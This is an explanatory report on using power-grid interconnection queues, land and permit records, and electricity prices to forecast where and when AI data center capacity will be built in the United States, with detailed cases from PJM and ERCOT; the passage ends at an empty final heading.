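# Using the Cost of Power and Land to Forecast Where AI Computing Capacity Will Be Built

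## What power and land can reveal before a data center opens

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The chips use a great deal of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so a developer needs a site and a power supply big enough for both the chips and their cooling equipment. Securing these usually takes longer than buying the chips, and it leaves traces such as utility applications, building permits and land sales. Forecasters can use these traces as leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the thing they help to forecast.

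Forecasters want to know how much computing capacity companies will build in total, where they will build it, and when it will start running. An indicator that predicts one of these well can predict the others poorly.

### From land option to full load

A developer usually starts a data center campus by paying a landowner for an option, which is the right to buy or lease a site within an agreed period. The two sides negotiate that period, so it has no standard length. Because the option is a private contract, the public record tends to begin later, with a deed, a recorded lease or an application to rezone. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* describes local approvals as a major source of risk and delay. Brokers also keep commercial records of powered land, meaning sites with a contractual right to electricity or a credible path to one.

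Next the developer asks the local utility for power. A campus of this size is a large load, a single customer big enough to need its own grid study (in Texas, 75 megawatts or more). *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) divides the American process into seven phases, running from informal talks and a formal application through screening and two detailed studies to a signed agreement and construction. The system impact study tests whether the grid can carry the new demand reliably. The facility study then identifies the equipment the connection needs. In 2025 the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, set a target of 90 days for most large-load requests, according to *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Western utilities that study requests one after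 another take much longer. Often only a total is made public during these months, so outsiders can seldom see who filed a request, for which site, or how far it has got.

The agreement that follows the application specifies the size of the connection and who pays for new equipment, and the utility may require a deposit or other security. Negotiating it can take months. Evidence of the agreement appears in filings with state regulators and in the totals of contracted demand that some utilities publish. A signed contract is better evidence than an application that the data center will be built, because a developer who withdraws after signing loses money.

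Construction of the data center and of a new transmission line then proceeds on separate schedules. Thomas and Matevosyan estimate two to three years for a new data center and about ten for a new transmission line, counting planning and permits. Powell and colleagues give six to twelve months for designing and building a data center, which seems to fit a single building better than a campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents the research group's open database of the largest AI sites, gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

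Construction leaves more evidence than any other step. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Building permits, water permits and tax agreements add floor plans, addresses and owners. Satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then the rows of cooling units and the substation that distinguish a data center from a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that draws on similar images.

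Once the substation and the lines behind it are ready, the utility energizes the site, meaning it connects the campus and lets it draw power, though not necessarily at full capacity. The time to power is the wait between requesting electricity and receiving it. Powell and colleagues report that this wait can now reach five to seven years or more where the grid needs upgrades. One veteran developer recalled that, not long ago, it was possible to get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. Developers who cannot wait build on-site generation. Gas turbines need air permits too, so a project that isn't on the utility's list can still appear in the environmental regulator's records.

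Chips arrive late in a data center's construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows about half a year for a large purchase. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves time for interior work, racks and networking, and it assumes a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Chip purchases appear in estimates of what each company owns, but seldom in records of a particular site. A data center can take years more to reach full load, as Kahrl and Frick (2026) point out in *Speed to Power*. The best record of that load is the utility's meter, which outsiders rarely see.

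### Two queues that people confuse

American grid operators and utilities keep a generation queue for proposed power plants and batteries, and a separate large-load queue for proposed customers, including data centers. *Queued Up* (2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey, covers only requests to connect generators and storage. At the end of 2025, these came to 1,312 gigawatts of generation and 749 gigawatts of storage. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that these figures exclude data centers, so the combined total of about 2,000 gigawatts measures proposed supply.

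The split has legal and practical origins. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the connection of plants that sell into interstate wholesale markets, which go through a fairly standard process. Utilities have a duty to serve customers and handled new demand case by case. While demand grew slowly and in many places at once, few people needed a list of it. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that FERC take authority over large loads and standardize the studies. Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster* reported that the commissioners declined in June 2026. They told regional grid operators to improve their own rules. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* says the operators could instead defend not doing so.

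The United States has no single large-load queue, and the regional queues are hard to compare. Texas had more than 410 gigawatts of requests in March 2026, while the operator for much of the Midwest had about 13. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what each operator counts. New York's approach also differs, as it includes large loads in its interconnection queue, according to NYSRC's *De-Carbonization / DER Report* (2026).

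Data centers indirectly affect the generation queue. Proposed gas capacity rose by nearly 68% in the year to June 2026, and S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) attributes much of the rise to demand from data centers. The effect was strongest in places such as the Southeast, where gas now makes up 46% of proposed capacity outside the organized markets. But rule changes can hide this effect. The queue at PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia and much of Ohio, fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026) because PJM had closed it to new requests while clearing a backlog and bringing in stricter rules. Projects totaling more than 200 gigawatts then qualified for the first round of studies under the new system, so the drop was not evidence of a collapse in building.

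The generation queue has the advantage of decades of recorded outcomes. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition of *Queued Up*. Developers withdraw more than 40% of capacity even after signing a connection agreement. Completed projects typically take over five years from request to operation. Texas has the highest completion rate, at 22%, The Texas Tribune reported, though that figure counts projects rather than capacity. Approval does not guarantee construction either. More than 100 New York projects have cleared their studies since 2019, but only 14 were in active construction, according to NYISO's *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026).

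These rates are a reason for caution about queues in general, but they don't apply directly to data centers. Unlike a wind farm, which needs a windy site, a data center can go almost anywhere with reliable power and fast internet, so a developer may apply in several states and build wherever electricity is available first. Powell and colleagues note that some analysts think there are as many as ten requests for every data center that companies will finish. Many of those requests will fail even though the project is built elsewhere.

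### From megawatts to chips

Suppose a site opens with 100 megawatts of installed capacity, the most power the finished facility can use, cooling included. To turn that into chips, a forecaster first removes the overhead. Epoch AI divides by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to that of its computing equipment. It assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, which leaves 83 or 71 megawatts for computing. A further factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The rest is division:

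Number of chips = facility power ÷ (peak PUE × 1.14 × server power per chip)

A rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system holds 72 chips and, according to Mughees and colleagues, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. That is 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the rack's processors, memory and networking. The 100-megawatt facility therefore holds about 27,700 chips in the most favorable case and 19,600 in the least favorable. Epoch AI based the factor of 1.14 partly on the design of an earlier Nvidia rack, so it is only approximate for this one.

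A count of chips is still a poor measure of computing, because each generation does more work per watt. Converting a forecast in megawatts into computing therefore requires a date and a guess about the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equal in performance to 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. For the third quarter of 2028 it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, so power would grow by two thirds while computing would grow to about four and a half times its present level. A 100-megawatt facility with a peak PUE of 1.2 would provide about 70,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio of computing to power, and about 190,000 at the projected ratio.

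The figure for a data center's power capacity may be an estimate. When Epoch AI has no direct figure, it estimates capacity from the number and size of the cooling units, and it expects the result to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true computing power about 80% of the time. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

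Records of a site's power capacity also don't distinguish AI from ordinary cloud computing. A hundred megawatts of web servers can produce the same entry in a grid connection queue, and the same land sale, as a hundred megawatts of AI chips. Heavy outdoor cooling is a useful clue to AI use, but Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors, with no obvious cooling fans visible from above. Even when the hardware is known, it may be unclear who will use it, because AI companies rent much of their capacity under private contracts.

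### How to score an indicator

Kahrl and Frick list the main near-term uncertainties in forecasting large loads, including whether customers finish their projects, when service begins, how fast demand ramps up, where it appears and how high it peaks. Five measures address most of these uncertainties, and a hypothetical example shows how they work.

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster in January 2024 uses a list of requests to predict that one region will have 1,000 megawatts running by January 2027, out of 4,000 nationally. In January 2027, 400 megawatts from the list have just opened, a 100-megawatt site that was not on the list is also running, and the national total is 2,500. Another 200 megawatts from the list open a year late.

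| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Realization rate | Megawatts running by the promised date, as a share of those on the list | 40% |
| Error in timing | Actual opening date against promised date | 12 months late for 200 megawatts |
| Error in regional share | Forecast share of national growth (25%) against actual share (20%) | 5 percentage points too high |
| Sites missed | Capacity that opened without appearing on the list, as a share of all that opened by the date | 20% |
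| Notice given | Time from forecast to opening | 36 months for the sites that opened on time |

Signals that give more notice can be less reliable. A land option may come years before a data center opens but rarely lead to one, whereas a finished roof is strong evidence but comes only about five months before the chips run. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computers come online, so two honest scorers can disagree about when the same building opened. Missed sites are the hardest to count because the list used for checking is also incomplete, and a site absent from both the forecast and that list never enters the score. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

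### Forecasting the total and forecasting the place

In the invented case, the forecaster overshot the national total by 60% but missed the region's share by only five points. This can easily happen in practice. If developers everywhere file three requests for every campus they mean to build, the requests will add up to three times too much, but each region's share will be about right. A forecaster who works from chip supply might instead get the national total right without knowing which of the three sites a developer will choose.

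Forecasts of total electricity demand have a poor record. Kahrl and Frick calculate that American utilities in the 1970s overestimated five-year sales growth by the equivalent of roughly 130 gigawatts of peak demand, and they cite data centers in the early 2000s as another reason for caution. In 2025, forecasters expected the national summer peak to rise by 166 gigawatts by 2030. If half of that growth never appears, the error will still be smaller than the one in the 1970s.

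Regional shares, by contrast, go wrong because utilities treat data centers' requests for power differently. In an Electric Power Research Institute survey of 24 utilities, cited by Powell and colleagues, ten included the full requested capacity in their forecasts, eight included a reduced amount and six left the requests out. A region whose utility counts every request will therefore appear to be gaining on a region whose utility counts none, even if developers have filed identical plans in both.

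## Electricity prices and where American data centers went

Forecasters can use electricity prices to compare regions without relying on how each utility counts requests. Power is also a large running cost for a data center, so they might expect developers to build where it is cheapest. Several researchers have checked that expectation against the sites developers chose.

The price of electricity can mean the retail, wholesale or capacity price. Customers pay the retail price, which covers wires and other fixed equipment as well as electricity. Power plants receive the wholesale price for each unit they generate and, in some regions, a capacity price for promising to be available in a future year. The location studies mostly use retail prices, which exist even in parts of the country without a wholesale market.

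### Where developers built

*Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) compares two kinds of data center operator in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and the AI boom. Third-party operators rent space in their buildings to other firms, while cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their own sites and sell computing over the internet. The paper models how a county's population density, industries and operating costs predicted where new data centers opened.

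Third-party operators accepted higher costs to be in cities, close to customers such as hospitals and trading firms. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one third-party data center, while many mid-sized cities had none. Cloud providers concentrated their buildings in a few thinly populated places with cheap electricity, land and construction. Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?*, an account of the research from Pan Fang's university, notes that many AI workloads can run from such places too. The cloud pattern is therefore the better guide to AI. But cloud providers chose very few of the many American counties with cheap power and land, so low cost seems to make a county a candidate without determining which candidates are chosen.

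*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, a 2026 article in *Nature Cities*, covers more recent sites. It maps 4,283 data centers, and NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5% of them were in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. This conflicts less than it seems to with the cloud providers' preference for low density, because metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, including farmland at the edges, and a count of buildings gives a small server room the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

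To explain the counts, the researchers used negative binomial regression, which suits data where most places have none of something and a few have a great many. The model has this form:

log(expected number of data centers) = constant + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a local characteristic measured in standard deviations from its average. Raising x by one standard deviation multiplies the expected number of data centers by e^β, where β is the coefficient on x. The table gives each coefficient and the percentage change it implies.

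| Characteristic | 910 cities | 2,137 counties |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of local power plants | 1.324 (+276%) | 0.458 (+58%) |
| IT employment | 0.719 (+105%) | 0.302 (+35%) |
| Broadband quality | 0.444 (+56%) | 1.026 (+179%) |
| Retired coal plants | 0.162 (+18%) | 0.104 (+11%) |
| Energy spending | 0.130 (+14%) | −0.001 (not significant) |
| State tax incentive | 0.126 (+13%) | −0.043 (not significant) |
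| Variability of electricity prices | −0.041 (not significant) | −0.110 (−10%) |
| Stress on the grid | 0.077 (not significant) | −0.489 (−39%) |
| Land prices | Not included | 0.040 (not significant) |

Local power plants and good internet connections stand out in both columns. The power plant result is probably too strong, because the researchers adjusted IT employment and energy spending for population but did not adjust power plant capacity. Houston and New York have a lot of generation partly because they are big. At the county level, developers also seem to avoid unstable electricity prices and strained grids.

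None of these variables directly measures the price of electricity. Energy spending rises with consumption as well as price, so its positive coefficient for cities doesn't mean that developers prefer expensive power. Land prices made no detectable difference, but the estimates came from a model calibrated on 2010 data. County averages also don't distinguish a field beside a substation from one ten miles away.

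In *Hyperscale Data Centers*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, Schroeder (2025) directly tested whether electricity prices predicted where data centers were located. Schroeder located 414 sites belonging to large operators and found that a negative binomial model fit the county counts badly. Most counties had no sites, while Loudoun County in Virginia had 78. Schroeder therefore estimated first the odds that a county had any site and then, among counties with at least one, the number of sites.

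Higher electricity prices were associated with fewer data centers in both models, but neither result was statistically significant. In the first, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour was associated with about 4% lower odds, but the data were consistent with anything from 14% lower to 6% higher. Population and fast fiber connections had much clearer effects. Schroeder points out that large operators negotiate private rates with utilities, so a published average may be a poor measure of what they pay, which would make a real effect harder to find.

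A simpler comparison has the opposite sign. Kay, Reaser and Taylor found in *Processing Power* (2026) that industrial customers paid an average of 8.07 cents per kilowatt-hour in counties with data centers or plans for them, and 7.70 cents elsewhere. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the counties with data centers were also much larger and richer.

Kay and colleagues also calculated where the country's computing would have run in 2024 and most of 2025 if a planner had sent each hour's work to the cheapest idle power plants. Texas would have hosted about 49% of it, compared with its actual share of 11.7%. The region covering Virginia and the Carolinas would have hosted 0.78%, compared with an actual 38.8%. The calculation leaves out construction costs, grid connections and the need to be near users, so a close match is not expected. Still, a forecaster who ranked regions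 by the cost of generating power would have put Virginia and the Carolinas, the country's largest cluster, near the bottom.

### The disagreement about taxes

Rice Business ranks tax incentives below power, water and internet access. Schroeder treats taxes as a leading factor, finding that each extra percentage point of sales tax was associated with about 12% lower odds of a county having a large data center. But that result's p-value is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and sales tax had no significant effect on the number of data centers in a county.

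The *Nature Cities* result on tax incentives depends on how the researchers set up the model. Tax incentives had a positive effect across cities but none across counties. In a simpler model of the city data, the coefficient turned negative, at −0.130. When the researchers let the data determine how much the counts varied, which gave a much better fit, the coefficient was 0.159 but no longer significant. Among cities that already had a data center, it was almost zero. The coefficient on local power plants stayed positive and significant in every version.

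Part of the trouble is that both tax measures are the same for every county in a state, so thousands of counties provide fewer than fifty independent comparisons. States that offer tax breaks also differ in many other ways. The measures themselves differ too, because Schroeder used published sales tax rates, which a company with an exemption doesn't pay, while the *Nature Cities* study used the incentives. Kay and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gargano and Giacoletti, which found that the incentives do shift data centers between states. That can be true even if power matters more. A developer might rule out states that can't supply power to a site on time, then use taxes to choose among the rest.

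### What cheap power is worth to an AI campus

A campus that draws a full gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so it would save about $175 million a year at a site where power costs $20 less per megawatt-hour. That $20 difference is more than five times the price gap Kay and colleagues found between counties with and without data centers.

The campus itself costs far more. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. Newer systems may have changed those figures. At $55 billion, five years of the $20 saving would come to less than 2% of the total.

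Electricity is also a small share of the total cost. At the 8.07 cents per kilowatt-hour that industrial customers paid in counties with data centers, the campus would spend about $710 million a year on power. If the owner spreads the cost of the Nvidia equipment over five years and everything else over fifteen, the campus itself costs about $8.3 billion a year. Electricity is then about 8% of the combined total, and less once the owner counts interest and staff.

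Delay can cost more than expensive power. At the chips per megawatt given in the previous section, a gigawatt campus would hold 196,000 to 277,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Each chip would have to earn between $0.87 and $1.22 an hour, after other running costs, for one month of operation to match a year of the $20 saving. Companies rented out the much older H100 chip for roughly $2 an hour in 2025. At that rate, a month's delay would cost the campus about $290 million to $400 million in revenue, and six months' delay would cancel out at least ten years of electricity savings.

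This somewhat overstates the loss. A developer who learns of a delay early can postpone buying chips, and may earn the same revenue later with better ones. The loss is worst when the chips have already arrived. Equipment that costs $35 billion and lasts five years loses nearly $600 million in value each month, whether or not it has power.

On the same figures, a sales tax might affect a developer's choice more than the price of power does. Each percentage point of tax on $35 billion of equipment adds $350 million at the start, as much as the $20 saving on power yields in two years.

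Kay and colleagues' imaginary planner also saved surprisingly little. Moving all the country's computing to the cheapest generators would have cut costs by $50 million to $100 million in most months, or roughly $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. That total, for every data center in the United States, is about 1% to 2% of the cost of a single one-gigawatt campus. An owner might still choose on price between two sites that offer power on the same date, especially if it expects to stay for twenty years. But an AI developer has good reason to pay more for a site that opens sooner.

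### Data centers also change prices

A second problem with comparing electricity prices and data center locations is that each can affect the other. Developers may look for cheap power, and their data centers may then raise its price. A later map could show data centers in places with high prices even if every developer had chosen the cheapest site available.

Kay and colleagues estimated the second effect with a model of 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units. For each hour, the model switches on available units, cheapest first, until they meet demand, and the cost of the last unit sets the wholesale price. They then subtracted the electricity used by data centers from demand and ran the model again. The difference between the two prices is the amount data centers added to the wholesale price.

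The economists found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average across the country. In Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%. In Texas, which had the second-largest amount of data center capacity, it was under $1, and the economists think this is because power plants were built quickly there. The same new demand can therefore raise prices by very different amounts, depending on how much spare generation a region has.

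The model simplifies the grid. It holds electricity trade between regions fixed, so it assumes that local plants serve every data center, and it relies on a guess about how hard each one runs. The correlation between its prices and real ones is only 0.31 for hourly prices but 0.68 for annual averages. The broad regional differences it finds are more reliable than its estimate of the effect in any particular month.

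Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices in 2028 will be about 20% higher than without data centers if developers build 60% of what they have planned, and about 50% higher if they build everything and run it at full power. These figures aren't independent evidence of where data centers will go, because the economists started from a list of planned sites.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, which total 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Higher wholesale prices made up 68% of the increase and transmission charges the rest. When they allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. The small effect Texas has seen so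 far may therefore not last if demand grows faster than supply, although developers are unlikely to complete every announced project.

### Why retail prices can fall

Wholesale prices are only part of what households and businesses pay. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. They attribute this to the fixed cost of equipment such as power lines, which retail rates also cover. If a data center uses equipment with spare capacity, the utility can spread that cost over more units of electricity.

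To separate cause from effect, the study used the length of highway in each state under the 1947 interstate plan to predict data center capacity. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, and the cable attracted data centers. The method works only if the highways affect today's electricity prices solely through data centers, after accounting for population and economic output. The results are also less reliable because the highway plan was a fairly weak predictor of data center capacity over the full period. It was a stronger predictor for 2019 to 2024, and the estimated effect on prices for those years was about half as large but still negative.

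*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite using the same commercial database of data centers. Electricity prices rose more in counties with more data center growth, with coefficients of 0.007 to 0.009. The study covered counties from 1995 onward and predicted data center growth from each county's distance to old fiber routes and its share of the urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. When counties were compared only with others in the same state, the coefficient fell to 0.001 and was no longer significant.

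The size of even the larger effect is unclear. The economists describe their coefficients as approximate percentage changes, but the average price change in their data, 0.038 over 25 years, looks much more like 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour than 3.8%. The comparison within states may also miss part of the effect, because a utility usually charges the same rates across many counties, so a data center in one county can raise bills in all of them. In a later version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues predicted data center growth in a new way, based partly on terrain suited to long-distance routes, and again found that electricity prices rose, but only after some time.

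These results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Kay and colleagues derive a condition for when new demand can lower bills, on the generous assumption that it requires no new fixed equipment:

s ≥ (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η)

Here s is the share of the average bill that pays for fixed costs, d is the proportional increase in electricity use, and η is the percentage by which supply grows when the wholesale price rises by 1%. If data centers increase electricity use by 10% and η is 1, bills can fall only where fixed costs make up at least 52% of them. That threshold rises to 81% if supply is tight and η is only 0.25. The economists put the threshold at 56% for the median region.

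Watten and colleagues studied a decade in which most of the country had spare power, and warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Their finding also suggests that retail prices are an unreliable way to detect data centers. Virginia's data centers use more than 20% of the state's electricity, yet rates there rose by about the national average.

### PJM's capacity auctions

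Capacity prices respond earlier because they are set for a future year. The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available for a year that starts in June.

| Year beginning | Auction held | Price per megawatt per day in most of the region |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | December 2022 | $28.92 |
| June 2025 | July 2024 | $269.92 |
| June 2026 | July 2025 | $329.17 |
| June 2027 | December 2025 | $333.44 |

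A campus that needs a gigawatt of capacity would have seen its annual cost rise from about $11 million at the first price to about $122 million at the last. If the campus ran at full load all year, the increase would add nearly $13 per megawatt-hour. That is a large increase for electricity prices, but it is small compared with the cost of a few months' delay.

PJM bases the demand in these auctions on its own forecast of electricity use, which includes unfinished data centers that utilities expect to open. The capacity price can therefore rise before a data center opens, and a forecaster who treats the utilities' forecasts and the price as separate signs of growth is partly counting the same evidence twice.

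The auction prices are less useful for locating data centers. In July 2024 two areas had higher prices than the rest of the region because they could not import enough power. The price was $444.26 in the Dominion zone, which includes the huge cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, and $466.35 in the area around Baltimore, where two large power plants that were due to retire were not offered in the auction. A forecaster who looked for data centers where the price was highest would have picked Baltimore over northern Virginia. In both 2025 auctions the price reached a cap that applied to the whole region, so the differences between areas disappeared.

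The notice period has also shrunk. PJM designed the auctions to take place three years ahead, but after repeated postponements, the July 2024 auction came only 11 months before the year it covered. Any large data center due to open that year would already have been under construction.

### Reading a rising price

A rise in the local electricity price can mean that data centers are coming, that they have already arrived, or that the next ones will go elsewhere. PJM's capacity prices rose partly because of data centers that had not yet been built, while Virginia's wholesale prices rose because of existing ones. Kay and colleagues' list of planned sites suggests some movement away from Virginia and the Carolinas, whose share of national computing falls from 38.8% to 19.4% in their forecast period, while Texas's share rises from 11.7% to 21.8%. However, Virginia can lose share while still adding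 capacity, and long waits for a grid connection could explain the shift as well as high prices could.

Electricity prices can also rise for other reasons. Wholesale prices jumped in 2022 when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made natural gas more expensive. In California, where data centers grew slowly, average retail prices rose nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs.

To tell these apart, a forecaster needs the dates of other events. If prices rise soon after a utility starts supplying power to several campuses, and rise less in neighboring areas that buy the same gas, the data centers are a likely cause. If capacity prices rise while electricity use stays flat, the market may be reacting to a forecast, and signed contracts or construction would be better evidence that the forecast is right. Canceled applications in the expensive region and new ones from the same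 companies elsewhere would suggest that developers are leaving. A steady price doesn't rule out growth. Texas added data centers for years with little effect on its wholesale price.

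## Texas: 474 gigawatts of requests and what was connected

Electricity prices gave little sign of data center growth in Texas, but requests to connect to the grid rose sharply. The large-load queue at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 474 gigawatts in June 2026. As of that month, the record for peak demand on the ERCOT grid was 85.5 gigawatts.

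Nobody expects developers to build all of the 474 gigawatts requested. A forecaster still needs to know roughly how much they will build, and whether such an inflated queue can help predict where.

### How the queue grew

Large-load requests to ERCOT totaled 226 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By March 2026 the total was about 410 gigawatts. That month ERCOT was still processing 137 new submissions for about 140 gigawatts by 2036, or roughly a gigawatt each, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). The total was 438 gigawatts when *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported that state regulators had approved a new process for handling requests. ERCOT's chief executive then told a Texas Senate committee that the June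 total was 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers (Vegas, *ERCOT Update*, 2026).

The total sometimes falls. Cancellations slightly reduced the queue in February and early March, and ERCOT's April count of 445.8 gigawatts was higher than the figure Walton reported in June.

ERCOT's old process reviewed projects one at a time and suited a queue of 40 to 50, but 225 new requests arrived in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A project that appeared stuck may therefore have been waiting for ERCOT or its utility, and its lack of progress is weak evidence of the developer's intentions.

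ERCOT's generation queue was 463 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, almost the same size as the 474 gigawatts of requests, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

### Requested, approved and running

The April snapshot from ERCOT (2026) divides the requests by how far they had advanced.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
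| Studies approved, but no approval to energize | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 321 gigawatts without studies include many projects that had barely begun, but ERCOT also uses this category for capacity that it reviewed and did not approve. That capacity stays in the category until someone finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels. Some of the 321 gigawatts may therefore belong to serious developers who chose sites where the grid was too weak.

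LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (2026), an anonymous compilation of ERCOT documents, calculates that only 0.9% of requested capacity was operating in March. This is not a realization rate, because most of the requests were for dates that had not yet arrived. New requests also lower the percentage even if every older project opens on time.

Comparing operating capacity with an older queue is fairer. The queue held 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024. If all the capacity operating in April 2026 had come from that queue, developers would have completed about 9% of it in 16 months. The true share must be lower, because some of that capacity was already running in 2024. But many of the unfinished projects were not yet due.

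### Three ways to count operating load

ERCOT publishes several figures for the load already operating, and they differ by as much as 2 gigawatts. Most of the difference comes from how ERCOT adds up the sites.

Suppose one data center has drawn as much as 100 megawatts in the past but peaked at 70 this month, and another reached its all-time high of 80 this month on a different day. Their all-time highs add up to 180 megawatts and their highs this month add up to 150, but in the pair's busiest hour they drew 140 together.

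The 5.9 gigawatts in the April table is the sum of each site's all-time high. In March, the sum of monthly highs was 3,883 megawatts, and the sites' highest combined draw at any one moment was 3,801 megawatts. (ERCOT's slides label these figures March 2025, apparently by mistake, since they come from a March 2026 presentation.) The all-time figure can only rise, because a site's old high still counts after the site cuts back. The monthly figure is better for tracking growth, and the simultaneous one shows how much the grid has to supply.

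ERCOT reported in its operational overview that it had approved 9,456 megawatts to energize as of July 2026. The sum of each site's highest draw that month was 4,370 megawatts, or 46% of approved capacity, up from 43% in March. A forecaster who counted every approved megawatt as running would have arrived at more than twice the actual amount.

Requests also turn into load slowly. The queue grew by about 64 gigawatts between March and June, while the monthly operating figure grew by about half a gigawatt between March and July. Even that small rise is uncertain, since ERCOT's May figure was slightly lower than April's.

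None of these totals measures AI computing. They include cryptocurrency mines and industrial sites, and they cover only projects that went through ERCOT's approval process, so they omit older data centers. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because ERCOT publishes few details of individual projects. It also combines the figures for utilities with fewer than five large customers to protect those customers' data.

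### The discounts in the 2025 forecast

ERCOT gets most of its information about future customers from utilities. It used to count mainly customers with contracts, but a 2023 law, House Bill 5066, required it to consider others too. If a utility officer signs a letter vouching for a customer who has no contract, ERCOT must accept the letter as reasonable. ERCOT's *Long term Load Forecast* (2025) warns that ERCOT has little data to verify these loads.

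In the 2025 forecast, contracts and officer letters brought expected demand in 2030 to 208 gigawatts. ERCOT then kept contracted loads at full size, reduced officer-letter loads to 55.4% of what utilities had reported, and reduced the data centers among them further, according to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Economic Analysis Update* (2025). A factory with an officer letter for 100 megawatts would therefore count as about 55 megawatts, and a data center with the same letter would count as less.

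With these discounts, the forecast for 2030 fell to 138 gigawatts. Utility Dive reported that the consulting firm Ascend arrived at 120 gigawatts by assuming delays and the same 55.4% success rate. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates ERCOT, allowed ERCOT to use the discounted forecast for planning. S&P Global reported that one commissioner urged ERCOT at a June 2025 meeting to "do better" at briefing the commission on how it made the adjustments.

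The summer of 2026 was an early test of the discounted forecast. According to Texas RE (2026), which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, the forecast included 7,627 megawatts of new loads by that summer. Of these, 4,894 megawatts had contracts and 2,733 had officer letters. In July, all the large loads that ERCOT had ever approved, old and new, reached only 4,370 megawatts, less than the contracted part of the forecast alone.

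The comparison is imperfect because the utilities' new loads may include customers too small for ERCOT's large-load count. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the forecast was still too high for 2026, at least on timing. It also casts doubt on counting contracts in full, since a customer can honor a contract and still start late or use much less power than it reserved.

A harder test of the same forecast comes in 2027, when it puts the summer peak at 103.7 gigawatts. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) reports that demand reached 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, 2026, breaking the 2023 record of 85.5. For the forecast to be right, the peak would have to rise by more than 12 gigawatts in one year, after rising by less than 6 in the previous three.

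### How the next forecast reached 368 gigawatts

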